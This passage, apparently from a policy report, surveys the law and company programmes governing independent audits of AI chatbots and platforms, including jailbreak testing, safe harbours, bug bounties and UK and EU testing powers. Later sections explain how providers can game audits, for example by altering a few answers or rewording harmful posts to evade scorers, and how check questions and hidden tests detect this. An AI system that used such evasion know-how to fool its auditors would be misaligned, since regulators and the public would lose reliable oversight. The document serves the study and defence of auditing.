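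Bates's interpretation did not depend on the researchers' purpose. It would equally protect someone who lied about their height on a dating site. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, nevertheless summarise the decision as a ruling about data collected for research. Because a trial court made the decision, other courts don't have to follow it.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Act the following year in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The Court held by six votes to three that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because that part of the Act covers people who enter areas of a computer that are closed to them, and the database was open to him. The Court called this a "gates-up-or-down" approach. In a footnote, it left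 open whether a contract can close the gate or only a technical barrier such as a password can.

After these decisions, a prosecutor would probably struggle to convict an auditor merely for talking to a public chatbot under a false name. The law on jailbreaking is less certain. An auditor who jailbreaks a chatbot to get a dangerous diet plan has not opened anyone's private file, because the plan did not exist until she asked for it. Using a jailbreak to obtain another customer's conversation is much closer to what the Act was written to prevent.

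Returning after a ban is also risky. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court in California held that breaking a site's terms is not enough for liability under the Act, but that Power Ventures had violated the Act by continuing to use Facebook after a cease-and-desist letter. An auditor who gets such a letter should talk to a lawyer before opening another account.

An auditor can comply with the CFAA and still be liable for breach of contract. hiQ Labs collected public profiles from LinkedIn, and in 2022 the same appeals court concluded that this probably did not violate the Act. Later that year, a judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's terms by scraping the site and by using contractors who created fake accounts. hiQ agreed to a $500,000 judgment against it.

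The threat of prosecution can discourage people even when a conviction is unlikely. Farley and Lansang quote an auditor who blamed the CFAA and said, "[Our] biggest barrier is probably legal". They add that this feeling persisted after courts narrowed the Act.

### Whether a biased answer is a security flaw

In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. To qualify, a person must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a "security flaw or vulnerability". They must also try to avoid harming anyone and use what they learn mainly to make that type of system or its users safer.

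Many AI audits fit the later parts of this definition better than the first. A CV-sorting program that ranks Lakisha below Emily may be completely secure, meaning no intruder can get in and no files are missing or misplaced. A chatbot that answers a teenager's ordinary question by encouraging them to skip meals can also be secure in this sense. A jailbreak looks more like a conventional security flaw because the tester defeats a protection the company built.

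Supporters of the policy see this gap. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* quotes Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of HackerOne, as saying that the department's language "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne runs programmes for reporting security flaws. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy lists discrimination, inaccuracy, toxicity and synthetic intimate images among the problems that may fall outside legal protections for security research.

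Some auditors describe any harmful answer as a "vulnerability". That might satisfy a sympathetic prosecutor, but using the word this broadly makes it less useful for deciding which tests need protection. It would be better for the policy to name discrimination and harmful advice explicitly.

A bias tester may not need the research exception. Under the same policy, breaking terms of service is not enough for a charge, and one example is creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing and rental websites. The tests in *Sandvig v. Barr* fit this example almost exactly. But the policy guides only federal prosecutors, and a later administration can withdraw it. State prosecutors can still use their own computer-crime laws, and companies can still sue.

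### The copyright rule on digital locks

A separate US law, Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can, on the Copyright Office's advice, grant temporary exemptions. Security researchers already had one, so AI researchers asked for something similar in the round that ended in October 2024.

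The Librarian refused, partly because the Copyright Office had concluded that section 1201 doesn't cover several common test methods, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. These methods are using jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban, and getting round limits on how quickly a user can send requests. The conclusion helped the researchers, and the Center's Hacking Policy Council had asked for that clarification.

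If a company threatens to sue under section 1201 over one of these methods alone, the auditor now has a strong reply. But a method that doesn't break a digital lock can still violate other laws. The clearest example is opening a new account after a ban, which the Copyright Office considers outside section 1201. *Power Ventures* suggests that it could violate the CFAA, and Anthropic and Meta both forbid it in their terms.

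Section 1201 could still apply to an auditor who breaks encryption. For example, the existing exemption may not cover an auditor who decrypts a phone app's content filter to look for bias in the words it blocks, rather than for a security flaw. The Justice Department and members of Congress wrote to the Copyright Office in support of protecting AI research. The next set of exemptions is due in 2027.

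### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to access a computer knowing that the access is unauthorised. It contains no general defence for research, and British security researchers have campaigned for years to add one. British auditors can't rely on *Van Buren* because it interprets an American statute.

EU countries have their own computer-crime laws, based on a 2013 directive that requires them to criminalise serious cases of breaking through a security measure to enter a system. Under the directive's preamble, a breach of a user policy or terms of service should not be the only basis for a prosecution. This is close to the result in *Sandvig v. Barr*, and it applies to more than researchers. A preamble guides courts but does not bind them, so an auditor still needs to check the law of the country she works in.

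### Material that is a crime to create or possess

A company can waive its own contract and authorise someone to use its computers, but it can't make child sexual abuse material lawful. US federal law makes it a crime to produce or possess such images, including computer-generated ones that are indistinguishable from photographs of a real child. The law has no general exception for researchers. A person charged with possession has a defence if they had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. This might help someone who came across an image by accident, but it is unlikely to help an auditor who deliberately tried to generate one.

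Testers may face legal risk even if the chatbot refuses, because an attempt can itself be a crime. A text-only test could also produce illegal content in Canada, where the definition of child sexual abuse material includes some written material. Given these risks, it is understandable that the McGill team left this category out.

The request could also lead to a police investigation. OpenAI and SpaceXSI say they report such material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and Anthropic reports it to "relevant authorities". None of them promises to exempt auditors. Such an exemption would be alarming, because an abuser could claim to be an auditor.

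As a result, the public knows least about some of the most serious failures. An auditor can use a substitute, as the Reuters reporters did when they gave Grok clothed photographs of consenting adults. If an image generator readily sexualises adults who have not agreed to it, there is reason to worry about children too. But the company may have a separate filter for children's pictures, which a test with adults would not check. The auditor can also study material that others have already published and report what she finds, as the Tech Transparency Project did. To test the filter directly, she would need legal protection, which Britain's new defence for authorised testers is meant to provide.

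The law allows more exceptions for other dangerous material. In Britain, it is a crime to hold information likely to be useful to a terrorist, which could include a bomb plan like those that GAO's investigators obtained. But the Terrorism Act 2000 allows a defence of reasonable excuse, and since 2019 it has listed journalism and academic research as examples. A campaign group would have to argue that its work is also a reasonable excuse. Stopping at the first feasible plan and storing it securely would make that argument much easier.

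Consent can determine whether a test involving intimate images of adults is legal. Britain has made it an offence to create, or ask someone to create, a fake intimate image of an adult without their consent. Testers can avoid this offence by using a volunteer who has agreed in writing to the specific test, although the company's contract may still forbid it. SpaceXSI now lists "undressing or nudifying real persons" among its banned uses, so the reporters could lose their accounts if they repeated the Reuters test.

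### Two lawsuits by X

X, formerly Twitter, has sued two groups that published critical research about it. It sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) in July 2023, after the group reported that hate speech was increasing on the platform and that X was not acting on it. X accused CCDH of breaching its terms by collecting posts automatically, and of using another organisation's login to reach data held by the company Brandwatch. It sought tens of millions of dollars for lost advertising.

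In March 2024 a federal judge in California, Charles Breyer, dismissed X's lawsuit against CCDH. "This case is about punishing the Defendants for their speech," he wrote. X had not sued for defamation, which would have meant arguing that the reports were false. Breyer held that X could not use a contract claim to recover money lost because of what CCDH published. He also rejected the CFAA claim because X had not described the kind of technical harm the Act covers. X appealed the ruling.

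The ruling is reassuring for auditors, but it relied partly on a California law that lets courts quickly dismiss suits aimed at speech. X filed its next case in Texas, where federal courts don't apply the state's similar law.

The defendant was Media Matters, a left-leaning American group that monitors the media. In November 2023 it published screenshots of ads for Apple, IBM and other large companies next to pro-Nazi posts on X. Several big advertisers then stopped buying ads there. X said that Media Matters had manufactured the result with its test account, but did not say that the screenshots were fake.

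According to X's complaint, Media Matters used an account more than 30 days old, which avoided an ad filter for new users. The account followed only 30 others, all extremists or major advertisers. The testers then scrolled and refreshed the feed so often that it showed 13 to 15 times as many ads per hour as an ordinary user would see. X said that nobody except Media Matters had seen ads from IBM, Comcast or Oracle beside the extremist posts. In August 2024 Judge Reed O'Connor refused to dismiss the case, deciding only that X's claims were strong enough to proceed if its allegations were true.

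Whether the test was fair depends on what Media Matters was claiming. X's chief executive had said that brands were protected from appearing beside Nazi posts, and a single genuine screenshot is enough to show that the protection could fail, however often the testers refreshed the page. But results from an account designed to make the pairing likely don't show an advertiser who is deciding whether to leave X how often its ads really appear next to those posts.

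An auditor can protect herself by publishing the details that X had to reconstruct from its own records. She should say which accounts the test user followed, how many times she refreshed the page and how many ads appeared without a problem. She should also say beside the screenshot that it shows a possible failure, not a typical one. These disclosures wouldn't prevent a lawsuit, but they would make it much harder to accuse her of hiding how she got the result.

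Winning in court can still be very expensive. The New York Times reported in July 2025 that Media Matters had spent about $15 million in 20 months on legal fees from X's lawsuits and government investigations. In one of those investigations, the FTC demanded documents from the group in May 2025. A federal judge blocked the demand that August, finding that it was probably retaliation for Media Matters' reporting.

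### Visa bans on heads of groups that study platforms

On 23 December 2025 the US State Department announced visa restrictions on five Europeans. One was Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who helped create the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. The other four ran organisations that scrutinise platforms or help victims of online abuse: Imran Ahmed of CCDH, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon of the German group HateAid.

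Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused them of leading organised efforts to make American platforms censor opinions they opposed. These groups do more than publish measurements. CCDH, for example, has urged advertisers and governments to pressure platforms, and people who value free speech can reasonably object to some of its demands. But the government could have answered those arguments without threatening to bar the people who made them from the country. The restrictions also did not depend on whether CCDH's tests were accurate or harmed anyone, so better methods could not have prevented them.

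Ahmed faced the threat of deportation because he is British but lives in the United States as a permanent resident, with an American wife and child. He sued the government the next day. On 25 December a federal judge in New York temporarily barred officials from detaining him. Ten months later, CCDH published its test of ChatGPT's alerts to parents.

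## Test channels opened by companies

AI companies can promise not to sue an auditor or close her accounts, though they can't stop a government from barring her from the country. A safe harbour is a promise or rule that protects good-faith testers from legal action, account bans or both. It is one kind of sanctioned test channel, meaning any arrangement in which a company or the law gives advance permission for a live audit.

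### Protection from lawsuits and from bans

In March 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposed that AI companies offer testers a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would not sue anyone who tested its systems in good faith and followed its published rules for reporting flaws, and it would waive any terms of service that forbade the test. Under the technical safe harbour, the company would try not to suspend testers' accounts and would restore any it had suspended by mistake. Testers need both because protection from lawsuits doesn't stop a company from suspending the accounts they need for their work.

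In return, testers would report flaws promptly and keep the details private for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would avoid harming users and stop if they came across other people's data. Anyone who followed these rules would qualify, whatever their job. In a dispute, the tester would have to show that they had followed the rules, so an attacker could not avoid a lawsuit just by claiming to be a researcher. Most importantly, the company must not be the only judge of good faith. The promise would still cover only lawsuits, since a company can't make promises on behalf of prosecutors.

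Researchers' accounts are harder to protect from suspension, because the company has to tell researchers from attackers. One solution in the paper is for a university or nonprofit to approve researchers in advance, let them use its API keys (codes that identify the customer sending a request), and answer for any misuse. The University of Michigan had already played a similar role for researchers who wanted Meta's data. The alternative is an open appeals process for suspended researchers, preferably with independent reviewers.

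### Seven developers in early 2024

The paper also compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. The results are now out of date, but they show the problems the proposal was meant to fix. The researchers knew of people who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised existing pictures. It gave no refunds, so the suspensions soon cost the artist hundreds of dollars. These cases came from the researchers' own contacts, so they can't show how common suspensions were.

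Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had a visible appeals process. Most of the safe harbours covered conventional security research, such as finding a way into someone else's account. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide alone who had acted in good faith.

OpenAI changed its policy after reading an early draft of the proposal. In a 2024 version of its rules on Bugcrowd, a service for reporting security flaws, OpenAI promised safe harbour for research on "model issues" that followed the policy. This was an improvement, but the researchers still found it unclear which tests the promise covered.

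### Where to send a flaw

Testers with permission also need somewhere to report what they find. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by many of the same researchers, called for standard reports, company programmes that accept all kinds of AI flaws, and a shared system for alerting every affected company. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) then examined 12 existing reporting systems and built a common reporting form.

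A study of 12 reporting systems found little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors, even though the same jailbreak can work on several companies' models. Three of the systems accepted anonymous reports. Only one gave guidance on reporting child sexual abuse material, which could be a crime to send even as evidence. Developers said they needed to know the model's version and whether the fault appeared on the website or through the API, but most forms asked only for the model's name.

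The new form has six required questions and can send one report to many developers and databases. It asks at the start about child abuse material and directs anyone who has found some to the proper authorities instead of accepting the report. The form makes a tester's work easier but gives her no legal protection, so she still depends on the promises of the companies that receive her report.

### HackerOne's standard promise

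On 20 January 2026, HackerOne introduced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that its customers can adopt. According to HackerOne (2026), adopters agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and not to take legal action over it. They also agree to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service and to support the researcher if someone else makes a legal claim about the authorised work.

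The promise extends beyond conventional security flaws to tests of unintended outputs and safety bypasses. HackerOne tells companies not to decide alone whether a tester acted in good faith, and not to withdraw protection retroactively. These terms closely match the 2024 proposal, and HackerOne lists the policy memo *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) among the recommendations it followed.

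A company that adopts the promise can authorise tests only of AI systems it owns or controls. Suppose an airline adopts the promise for a customer-service chatbot running on another company's model. The airline can agree not to sue a tester who gets the chatbot to insult passengers, but it can't stop the model's developer from objecting. Adopting the promise also doesn't change which of a company's products are open to testing, so a tester has to check the company's list of those products as well.

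HackerOne's older safe harbour for security research is on by default in new programmes, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. Those that do get a badge on their programme's page. When HackerOne launched the AI version, it named Anthropic, General Motors and the US Department of Defense as customers, but did not say whether any of them had adopted it.

The badge may not settle whether a tester is protected. Anthropic's older reporting programme, which stopped taking reports in May, had HackerOne's security safe harbour, but its entry for HackerOne's AI safe harbour was blank (Anthropic, 2026). The programme's rules excluded adversarial testing of Anthropic's models. They also gave the company "final and sole discretion" over who had acted in good faith, wording that the 2024 proposal had criticised and that HackerOne advises against. Anthropic has since moved these reports to a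 new programme, which may have different terms.

### What the companies offer now

OpenAI and Anthropic both give some researchers free use of their APIs. OpenAI offers up to $1,000 in credits to people at research organisations and nonprofits, according to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* describes a similar grant for AI safety research. Neither programme exempts researchers from the usage policy.

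OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* lists red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, among the subjects OpenAI wants to support. Yet OpenAI's usage policy bans "unsolicited safety testing". Approval doesn't guarantee that OpenAI will treat a researcher's test as solicited, though she might reasonably assume so. If OpenAI suspends her, she can appeal.

Companies also pay people to report flaws through bounty programmes. OpenAI (2026) launched one for safety in March. It pays for attacks that hijack an AI agent through text planted by someone else, if they work at least half the time. It also pays for ways to get around account bans and bot detection, so it may reward someone for reporting a method that sock-puppet auditors want to keep using.

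OpenAI's public programme excludes jailbreaks, though the company sometimes runs private programmes for particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons. OpenAI may also reward reports of other flaws that lead directly to harm and have a specific fix. A flaw that leads a chatbot to give a 13-year-old a dangerous diet plan might qualify, but the tester would learn whether it did only after reporting it.

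Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of harmful requests. The jailbreak must extract detailed information about biological threats. Accepted testers get free access to a version of the latest model with its current protections, and must sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say they took part, but they can't publish a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it.

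SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google's programme for AI flaws excludes jailbreaks, alignment issues and prompt injections, which are attacks that hide instructions in text the model reads. It says Google still wants to hear about jailbreaks and alignment issues through other channels. Longpre and colleagues instead report that Google accepts three of the four kinds of prompt attack it defines. A tester would have to ask Google which account is right.

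| Programme | What the tester gets | Main limit for an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI researcher access | Up to $1,000 in API credits | Usage policy still applies |
| OpenAI safety bounty | Payment for flaws in agents and account controls, among others | Jailbreaks only in private programmes |
| Anthropic researcher access | Usually $1,000 in API credits | Usage policy still applies, and credits don't work in the Claude app |
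| Anthropic safety bounty | Up to $35,000 and a free test model | Biological threats only, with no publication without consent |
| Google AI bounty | Payment for security and abuse flaws | No jailbreaks or alignment issues |

None of these programmes clearly covers the most informative audits of public chatbots. CCDH, for example, needed linked parent and child accounts on ChatGPT's public product and freedom to publish the results. API credits would not have helped, and a bounty for reports of hijacked agents does not cover whether a parent gets a warning. The programmes suit people who look for technical faults on the company's behalf. That work is useful, but it does not check whether the company keeps its promises to the public.

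### Letting a test run further without hurting anyone

A cooperating company can do more than give permission, because it controls the parts of the system that outsiders must leave alone. The simplest way to help is to mark test accounts. Anthropic's older programme asked security testers to register with a special email address and add their HackerOne name to each request. If persona tests were marked in a similar way, the company's staff would know not to call the police about an invented attacker.

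An advertising platform could also accept a marked ad and put it through every check without ever showing it. Each time the platform would have shown the ad, it would record that and show the person something else. Advertisers already use a related method, called ghost ads, to measure whether their campaigns work.

This would give the auditor much of what a withdrawn test leaves out, including who would have seen the ad and how often. It could also test some later checks, such as TikTok's second review of ads that reach a certain number of views, if the platform counted the withheld views. It could not test whether users would report the ad, because none would see it.

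Facebook went further with Web-Enabled Simulation (WES), which its engineers described in 2020. Bots acted as users on Facebook's real infrastructure but could not interact with real people. Some could play scammers while others played their targets, so engineers could see whether a change to the site made scams harder. Such tests can show whether the site lets a scammer contact a hundred strangers in an hour, though bots are a poor guide to how people feel about a scam. An outside auditor could learn a lot from such a system if Meta let her choose the bots' behaviour and publish the results.

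Hospitals use a similar method, called a silent trial, to test AI on real patients. The AI receives information about patients as they arrive, but doctors don't see its predictions, so it can't influence treatment. Researchers later compare the predictions with what happened. In a 2022 paper on silent trials, Kwong and colleagues described a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants. Its score for telling affected from unaffected infants, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, fell from 0.90 in earlier data to 0.50 in the silent trial. The infants' ages and the scan format had changed, among other things. After the researchers corrected these problems, the score rose to at least 0.85.

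A silent trial could also work for software that sorts job applications or flags suspicious payments, as long as people keep making the real decisions. A silent trial can't show how a doctor would respond to a wrong prediction. The researchers also need to decide in advance what to do if the AI seems to have detected an emergency that the doctors missed.

Antivirus companies solved a simpler problem with the EICAR file, a harmless 68-character program that they agreed their products would treat as a virus. If a scanner flags the file, the user knows the scanner is switched on and its warnings get through. The test doesn't show whether the scanner would recognise a new virus.

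Chatbot companies could agree on a sentence that their systems always treat as a sign that a child is in danger. A parent could type it into the child's account and see whether the alert arrived, without anyone reading an invented suicide note. This would have helped to explain why CCDH's parent accounts in the US and Canada received no alerts. An alert in response to the agreed sentence would have shown that the delivery system worked and that the fault probably lay in recognising the danger or in a reviewer's decision. But a company could pass this test and still miss most children who describe their distress in their own words.

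### A company that knows it is a test

All these designs require the company's cooperation, and several tell it which accounts or items are tests, so it could treat those better than it treats the public. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a related case that Reuters uncovered in 2025. Meta had tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to search its Ad Library for scams. It then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scam ads it found. Removing scams was good in itself, but it gave the regulators a misleading picture of the ads they had not searched for.

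Godinot and colleagues calculate how little cheating a company may need. Their example is a test of whether software gives favourable decisions to two groups at different rates. The auditor sends a set of invented people and measures the gap between the groups' rates. If the gap exceeds the auditor's limit, the company can pass by changing some of the answers:

minimum changed answers = (true gap − permitted gap) × number of people in the smaller group

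If the test has 200 men and 200 women, and the gap is one percentage point over the limit, the company needs to change only 2 of the 400 answers (0.01 × 200 = 2) to meet the limit.

An auditor can try to catch this by including check questions, whose normal answers she already knows. She could learn those answers by asking the same questions through the public API beforehand. If the company changes *m* of its *n* answers and can't recognise the *k* check questions, then:

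chance of catching it = 1 − (1 − *m*/*n*)ᵏ

With two changes among 400 answers and five check questions, the chance is only about 2.5%.

The researchers' solution is to hide the test in a much longer list of questions. The company answers the whole list and commits to its answers. The auditor then reads a random selection through private information retrieval, which lets her look up answers without revealing which ones she chose. The company would have to manipulate its answers to the whole list to be confident of passing.

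In simulations, this roughly doubled the chance of catching the company when there were few check questions. With 50 check questions, the chance rose from 68% to 90% for racial bias in data on criminal defendants. For a hate-speech dataset in which the smallest language group made up about 8% of the items, the chance rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

Much of this improvement depends on how the researchers set up the simulations. In all seven comparisons, the simulated company hid half its bias in the ordinary test. In the hidden test it hid all of its bias, to guard against an unlucky random selection, so it changed about twice the proportion of its answers as in the ordinary test. By the researchers' formula, a company facing a much larger selection would need a smaller safety margin, so the improvement would shrink.

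The company still knows that the long list is for an audit, so it can answer those questions differently from the public's. The method is also harder to apply to chatbots, because each message in a long conversation depends on the last reply, so nobody can list the questions in advance.

A company that knows how the auditor will score the results can also manipulate a test without knowing which accounts are involved. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, consider a platform whose feed has to stay below a published harm score. The platform can replace a hateful post with a reworded version that is just as hateful but is rated as mild by the scoring software. In their invented example, a platform could fill its feed with harmful posts and still meet a limit of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. They propose giving every version of a post the highest score that any version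 receives. Under that rule, the most profitable feed within the same limit contained no harmful posts. The auditor still has to decide which versions mean the same thing, and people will sometimes disagree.

### Protecting testers without identifying them

The two technical safe harbours proposed in 2024 differ in how much they reveal to the company. If a university's researchers all use the university's API keys, the company can see which requests are probably tests. An appeals process lets researchers look like ordinary users until the company suspends them, so it gives more realistic results. But a suspension midway through a two-month test could ruin the test, even if the company later apologises.

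An independent body could avoid both problems by keeping the list of test accounts. The company would treat every account normally, but before closing one or reporting its user to the police, it would ask the body whether the account belonged to a tester. The body would need someone on duty at all hours, because a real emergency could happen at any time. It should also log the company's questions and answer only those about accounts facing immediate action. Otherwise, the company could reconstruct the list by asking about every account. Each time the body identified a test account to the company, the auditor would have to replace it.

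It would also help if a company agreed to let an auditor test its product without notice at any time in the next year. If the company responded by behaving better all year, the public would benefit as much as the auditor. However, the company might still recognise the tests by their content.

The most direct way to detect special treatment of registered accounts is to compare them with unregistered ones. An auditor could create 200 similar accounts, register a random 100 with the company, and hold the same kind of conversation from each. If 10 registered and 30 unregistered accounts received harmful answers, the difference would be 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9 to 31, and would be unlikely to be due to chance. But the unregistered accounts could break the company's terms of service, and a safe harbour that covers only registered accounts would not protect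 an auditor who used them. The company should therefore agree to both kinds of account in advance.

### Who chooses the testers

Critics worry that companies will choose friendly auditors. The 2024 proposal reports a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped people get into its programmes. That impression came from informal conversations, so it is weak evidence about OpenAI.

Under Anthropic's current rules, a researcher who already works closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that employee to seek an exemption from the usage policy. If Anthropic approves the exemption, it labels the researcher's account. Someone whose last report embarrassed Anthropic is less likely to have a close collaborator there, though researchers who do have one may still be willing to criticise the company.

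The companies need some way to screen applicants. Anthropic sometimes receives thousands of applications for credits in a week, and says it can't explain each rejection. To prevent fraud, OpenAI checks that applicants and their institutions are genuine. Hackers have posed as security testers to Claude, which shows why such checks matter.

A company may screen out impostors, but it shouldn't choose testers by what they are likely to conclude. An independent body could check applicants and approve anyone who meets published conditions, while the company keeps the right to stop a test that is hurting someone. The company should also publish how many applicants it accepted, refused or never answered, so that outsiders can see whether its critics were accepted less often.

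An independent body can also come to favour the company, particularly if the company pays it. Most research on manipulated audits assumes that the auditor is honest, but *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers a platform that works through a colluding auditor. Its method compares each auditor's new reports with that auditor's history. This avoids penalising an honest auditor who gets unusual results, but it might not catch one who has favoured the company from the start.

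Publication rights matter as much as selection. Anthropic has a good reason to keep secret a working method for extracting biological weapons information, but preventing a tester from ever saying that a safeguard failed is much harder to justify. A fair agreement would give the company time to fix the fault, then let the tester publish the result without the dangerous details.

An agreement binds only the companies that sign it. A company that expects to do badly can refuse to open a channel, and an auditor who tests its system anyway is not protected by the promises other companies made.

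## Test powers and defences created by law

A law can apply to companies that refuse every voluntary arrangement. It can also exempt a tester from criminal liability, which no company can do. But so far, most of these laws give powers to officials or to the companies themselves, and much less to independent auditors.

### Britain's defence for authorised testers

Britain's law against child abuse images has hindered even child-protection groups that want to test image generators, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025). The foundation is a charity that finds such images online and works to remove them. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) reports that the law also kept AI developers from checking that their own safeguards worked.

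Section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which received Royal Assent on 29 April, lets a minister make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to certain crimes. The test must be to investigate whether someone has made or adapted technology to create prohibited material, such as a model that offenders have trained on abuse images, or to check whether the technology can be used to create it. The second purpose would cover an ordinary chatbot with a weak filter.

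An earlier version of the bill covered only child sexual abuse images. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister who took the change through the House of Lords, wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that the government had extended it to cover advice on grooming children, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The Act's list of crimes also includes requesting a fake intimate image, so the defence can cover an auditor's prompts as well as the results. Ministers can change the list.

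The regulations can attach conditions to each authorisation, and let the minister change, suspend or withdraw it. Testers may have to pay fees that cover the government's costs. The regulations can also make it a crime for testers to break their conditions, punishable only by a fine. More seriously, a tester who breaks a condition might also lose the defence. She could then be prosecuted for the images themselves, which can mean prison.

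The power to make regulations came into force on 29 June 2026, but ministers do not appear to have made any by early December, so the defence does not protect anyone yet. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, but not each authorisation, which the UK government calls "essentially a contractual or regulatory process". Ministers promised to bring together experts in AI and child safety to work out how to prevent leaks and look after the people doing the tests. These details will largely decide whether the defence is useful. For example, a rule that testers must delete every image immediately would reduce the risk of leaks but make the results harder to check.

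### Who could get authorisation

The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as likely testers. The minister can also authorise government officials. The Act does not exclude universities or journalists, but it does not guarantee them authorisation either. Fees could also put off a small research group.

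A company can't veto a tester the minister approves, so the scheme is more independent than one where the company chooses the tester. But the minister can turn down a critic of the government, or withdraw an authorisation after an embarrassing result. Published criteria and written reasons for each refusal would make that harder to do quietly.

The Scottish Parliament's *Third supplementary Legislative Consent Memorandum for the Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) records an argument about who should hold this power. A committee asked why Scottish ministers could not authorise testers themselves, or at least have a veto over regulations on Scottish matters. The UK government replied that separate schemes might set different rules, and that waiting for consent could delay the scheme. The committee pointed out that the two parliaments could instead pass matching laws. A single scheme is simpler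 for testers, who need only one authorisation for the whole country, but a tester whom the minister refuses has nowhere else in Britain to apply.

The defence also depends on somebody wanting to run a test. A developer that would rather not know what its model can do can choose not to apply, although an authorised charity could still test the model if it could get access. The children's charity NSPCC welcomed the defence but wanted testing to be compulsory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. In a written answer about compulsory testing in February 2026, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan said only that "no option is off the table".

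### Whether it covers products already in use

The Act does not limit the defence to unreleased models, though early news reports gave that impression. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*, for example, describes testers assessing models "prior to their release". The Scottish Government understood the Act to cover "existing and emerging technology", and the Home Office wanted testing to be continuous. The power to investigate models that offenders have adapted would also be nearly useless if it stopped at release, since those models are already in circulation. An authorised charity could therefore probably test a public chatbot such as Grok.

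The company might still object to the test. The defence covers only the listed crimes, which do not include unauthorised access under the Computer Misuse Act. It also leaves the terms of service in place, and section 111 gives ministers no power to make a company keep a tester's account open. If a charity asked a public image generator for prohibited pictures, the company could close the account after the first request and report the user to the authorities, leaving the charity without a test result even though it had a defence to the listed crimes. A British defence would not help against an American prosecution either. Charities will probably need the company's cooperation for any test longer than a few prompts, in which case the company will know it is being tested.

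The defence also covers only a narrow range of subjects. It would not protect a researcher who obtained a bomb plan, and it does not help with tests for racial bias or dangerous diet advice.

Testing may also be possible through Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator. The Act makes it a crime to possess a model adapted to create child abuse images, but gives a defence to Ofcom's staff and to people who assist Ofcom with its online safety work. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) compares this defence with those in Britain's older law on indecent images of children. Ofcom could therefore bring in outside experts for some tests without waiting for the new regulations.

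However, existing law does not give Ofcom authority over all chatbots (DW, *UK targets all AI chatbots after Grok uproar*, 2026). In a Lords debate, Baroness Doocey also cited a concern raised by Jonathan Hall, the government's independent reviewer of terrorism law, that the duties on illegal content may not apply to what a chatbot writes because a chatbot has no criminal intent (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

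Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers close these gaps by extending the Online Safety Act to AI services. They could give Ofcom the power to demand information from chatbot companies and fine them. Ministers must report their progress to Parliament by 31 December 2026, unless they have put forward draft regulations by then. The new duties would concern illegal content and serious crimes, so a chatbot that encouraged a teenager to skip meals might still break no rule that Ofcom could enforce.

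Without powers of this kind, governments depend on goodwill. Britain's AI Security Institute tests unreleased models by agreement with their developers. The US government had asked American companies not to share new models with the institute before release, and dropped that request only in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Stanciuc reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026) that the US government's own tests of models' hacking ability are also voluntary.

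### Data for researchers in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, and those duties begin in January 2027. OpenAI will have to assess the serious risks its service creates, pay for an independent audit each year and give researchers access to data.

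Under Article 40 of the Act, a researcher applies for that access to a national regulator, which can approve the request and order the company to provide the data. She must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds her work, be able to keep the data secure, and promise to publish her results free of charge. The research must concern "systemic" risks in the EU, a broad category including illegal content, threats to elections, and harm to children or to people's mental health. It can also examine whether the company's precautions work.

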